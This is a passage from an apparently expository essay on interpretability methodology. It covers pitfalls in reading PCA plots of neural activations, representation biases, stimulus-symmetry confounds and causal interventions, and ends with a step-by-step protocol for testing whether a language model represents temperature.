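Plots of class means should also show the single activations they average. Suppose the variance among activations for one value is 20 times the variance between the class means. Averaging 100 prompts per value reduces the first variance to 0.2 times the second, which makes the curve clearly visible, but the label still accounts for only about 5% of the variance of a single activation. The model computes with single activations, so a later layer could use the quantity only if it reads the few directions in which the class means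 differ.

A smooth line through the means can make the data look more orderly than they are. For their video experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues divided the car's positions into 100 bins and fitted a spline, a flexible smooth curve, through the bin averages. One could test whether the curve predicts anything by leaving out every second bin while fitting, then measuring how close the omitted averages and single activations lie to the curve. Activations whose similarity fades with the distance between car positions would also pass this test, so it can't show what causes the geometry.

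### What the leading components leave out

The controls so far guard against false positives, but researchers can also miss a variable that a network does represent. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether four other entries contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both without error on new lists.

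*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the last layer before the output, the easy fact accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two components shows two clusters for the easy fact but does not show the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network's answers about the easy fact were still perfect, but its answers about the hard one were at chance until they kept at least four.

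Both facts matter equally to the output, so variance is a poor guide to what a network uses. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed this by pushing activations along the direction for each fact, which reversed the answer about that fact without affecting the other. The hard fact needed a smaller push. A probe could decode the easy fact with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network.

The order of learning explains part of the difference, because the gap narrowed but didn't close when the networks learned the hard fact first. But the bias can also favour the feature that is harder to learn. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour faster. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule.

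In a temperature sweep, the leading components could reflect the similarity of the numerals, while a later component reflects a comparison with the freezing point, which takes more computation. A missing curve is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a variable. Researchers should also test smaller components, especially if the model's answers show that it has the information.

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a different reason why a plot can mislead. Its simplest example has four neurons that respond to directions on a ring, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and the neuron's preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

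Suppose a researcher shows four stimuli, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the neurons' preferred directions are the same four angles, each stimulus activates one neuron. Every pair of responses has a dot product of 0, so all four points are equally far apart, and any two components hold 67% of the variance. If the preferred directions shift by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71. Responses to neighbouring stimuli share one active neuron and have a dot product of 0.5, while responses to opposite stimuli still have a dot product of 0. The four points form a square, and two components hold all the variance.

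Both versions carry the same information. Subtracting the responses of two opposite neurons gives the stimulus's coordinate along their axis, so a linear readout recovers the direction exactly. One plot shows a ring and the other shows four unrelated points only because the neurons line up differently with the test stimuli.

The effect is small when many broadly tuned neurons cover the ring. The similarity of two suitably chosen stimuli can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.004 with forty. Narrower tuning makes the effect larger. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one experiment, 15 neurons lined up in four directions.

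Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 networks to reproduce rotated versions of one handwritten character. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two stimuli depended strongly on how the neurons lined up (a correlation of 0.76), but the accuracy of the reproduction did not (0.03). Two networks can therefore reproduce the character equally well and still produce different similarity tables. The argument applies to tasks in which all directions are equivalent, which excludes temperature because freezing and boiling have special status.

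They also ran rotated copies of an image through three standard vision models and found curves in the principal components. They present this only as an example of how similarity tables can vary. Since a small rotation changes most pixels only slightly, the pixels may well trace a similar curve. Applying the same analysis to the pixels would show how much the models add.

### Interventions outside the original template

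Of these controls, only a causal intervention tests whether the network uses a quantity. It is most informative when it is applied to text other than the sentence that produced the curve, as the count substitution in Claude 3.5 Haiku was.

The intervention also needs prompts on which the answer can change. Cacioli first planned to push activations while models compared plain numerals, but the models already got over 97% of those comparisons right, so the push had almost no room to shift their answers. He found an effect in an early layer of Llama only with less direct comparisons, such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", which the model got right 79% of the time. This effect also changed steadily with the size of the push, which random disturbance would be less likely to produce.

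Random directions are as easy a control to pass here as in the word grids, so researchers should also try a direction with similar variance that separates other properties of the same prompts. Removing attention heads tests which parts of the network build or read the curve, and one head can do both.

A model's failure on a task doesn't prove that it has no use for a quantity. The version of Llama without instruction training had number geometry at least as strong as that of the trained version, but it scored 50% on the comparisons because it couldn't follow the instruction. Such a model needs a test written as ordinary text for it to continue.

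### A protocol for temperature

The temperature experiment by Bhalla and colleagues used a single template. An extended version could go as follows.

1. **Build the crossed set.** Use every whole number from 10 to 99, so that digit count stays constant, and check that the model treats each as one token. Put each number into six different weather sentences, and each sentence after four unrelated openings of different lengths. That makes 2,160 prompts.
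2. **Fit and hold out.** Subtract each sentence's average activation, fit PCA to the class means from five sentences, and project the sixth onto the result. Plot the single activations too.
3. **Run the baselines.** Repeat the analysis with bus numbers in place of temperatures, with the input embeddings of the numerals, and with several networks that keep their embeddings but have random layers.
4. **Change the range.** Repeat the PCA for 10 to 69 and for 40 to 99. If similarity fades evenly with temperature, the arch should turn near 40 in the first and near 70 in the second.
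5. **Change the unit.** Temperatures of 10 and 35 degrees Celsius equal 50 and 95 degrees Fahrenheit. If the curve follows temperature, the change in activation from 10 to 35 °C should match the change from 50 to 95 °F. If it follows the numerals, it should match the change from 10 to 35 °F. Comparing changes avoids a constant shift caused by the word "Celsius".
6. **Intervene in a new sentence.** Take a prompt that gives the temperature as 5 °C, which is 41 °F. Add the class mean for 68 °F, subtract the one for 41 °F, and ask the model about the weather. A temperature signal should make the model answer as if it were 20 °C, which is mild. A numeral signal adds 27 to the number and should make it answer as if it were 32 °C, which is hot. For comparison, add the same difference taken from the bus-number sweep.

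Comparing units is a demanding test because Cacioli found that equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, had less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. A match between Celsius and Fahrenheit would therefore be strong evidence for a general representation of temperature, while a mismatch would leave open the possibility of a separate representation for each unit.

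| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Bus numbers give the same curve | the curve follows the numerals |
| The embeddings or random layers give the same curve | similar inputs are enough to produce it |
| The held-out sentence doesn't fit the components | the curve is specific to certain wording |
| The turn moves to the middle of each new range | the turn comes from PCA |
| A step stays at 32 °F and is absent for bus numbers | the activations mark the freezing point |
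| Changes in Celsius match the equivalent changes in Fahrenheit | the activations represent temperature across units |
| The intervention makes the model treat 5 °C as 20 °C | the model uses a temperature signal |
| The bus-number difference works equally well | the model uses the numeral and interprets it later |
| No clear curve appears, but the intervention works | the model has a usable variable that the plot misses |

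Even a successful intervention wouldn't show that the model needs the bend in the curve. To test that, the researcher could compare the curve with a straight line, as Wurgaft and colleagues did. If no intervention changes the answers, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, so it's worth trying several before concluding that the model doesn't use the curve.
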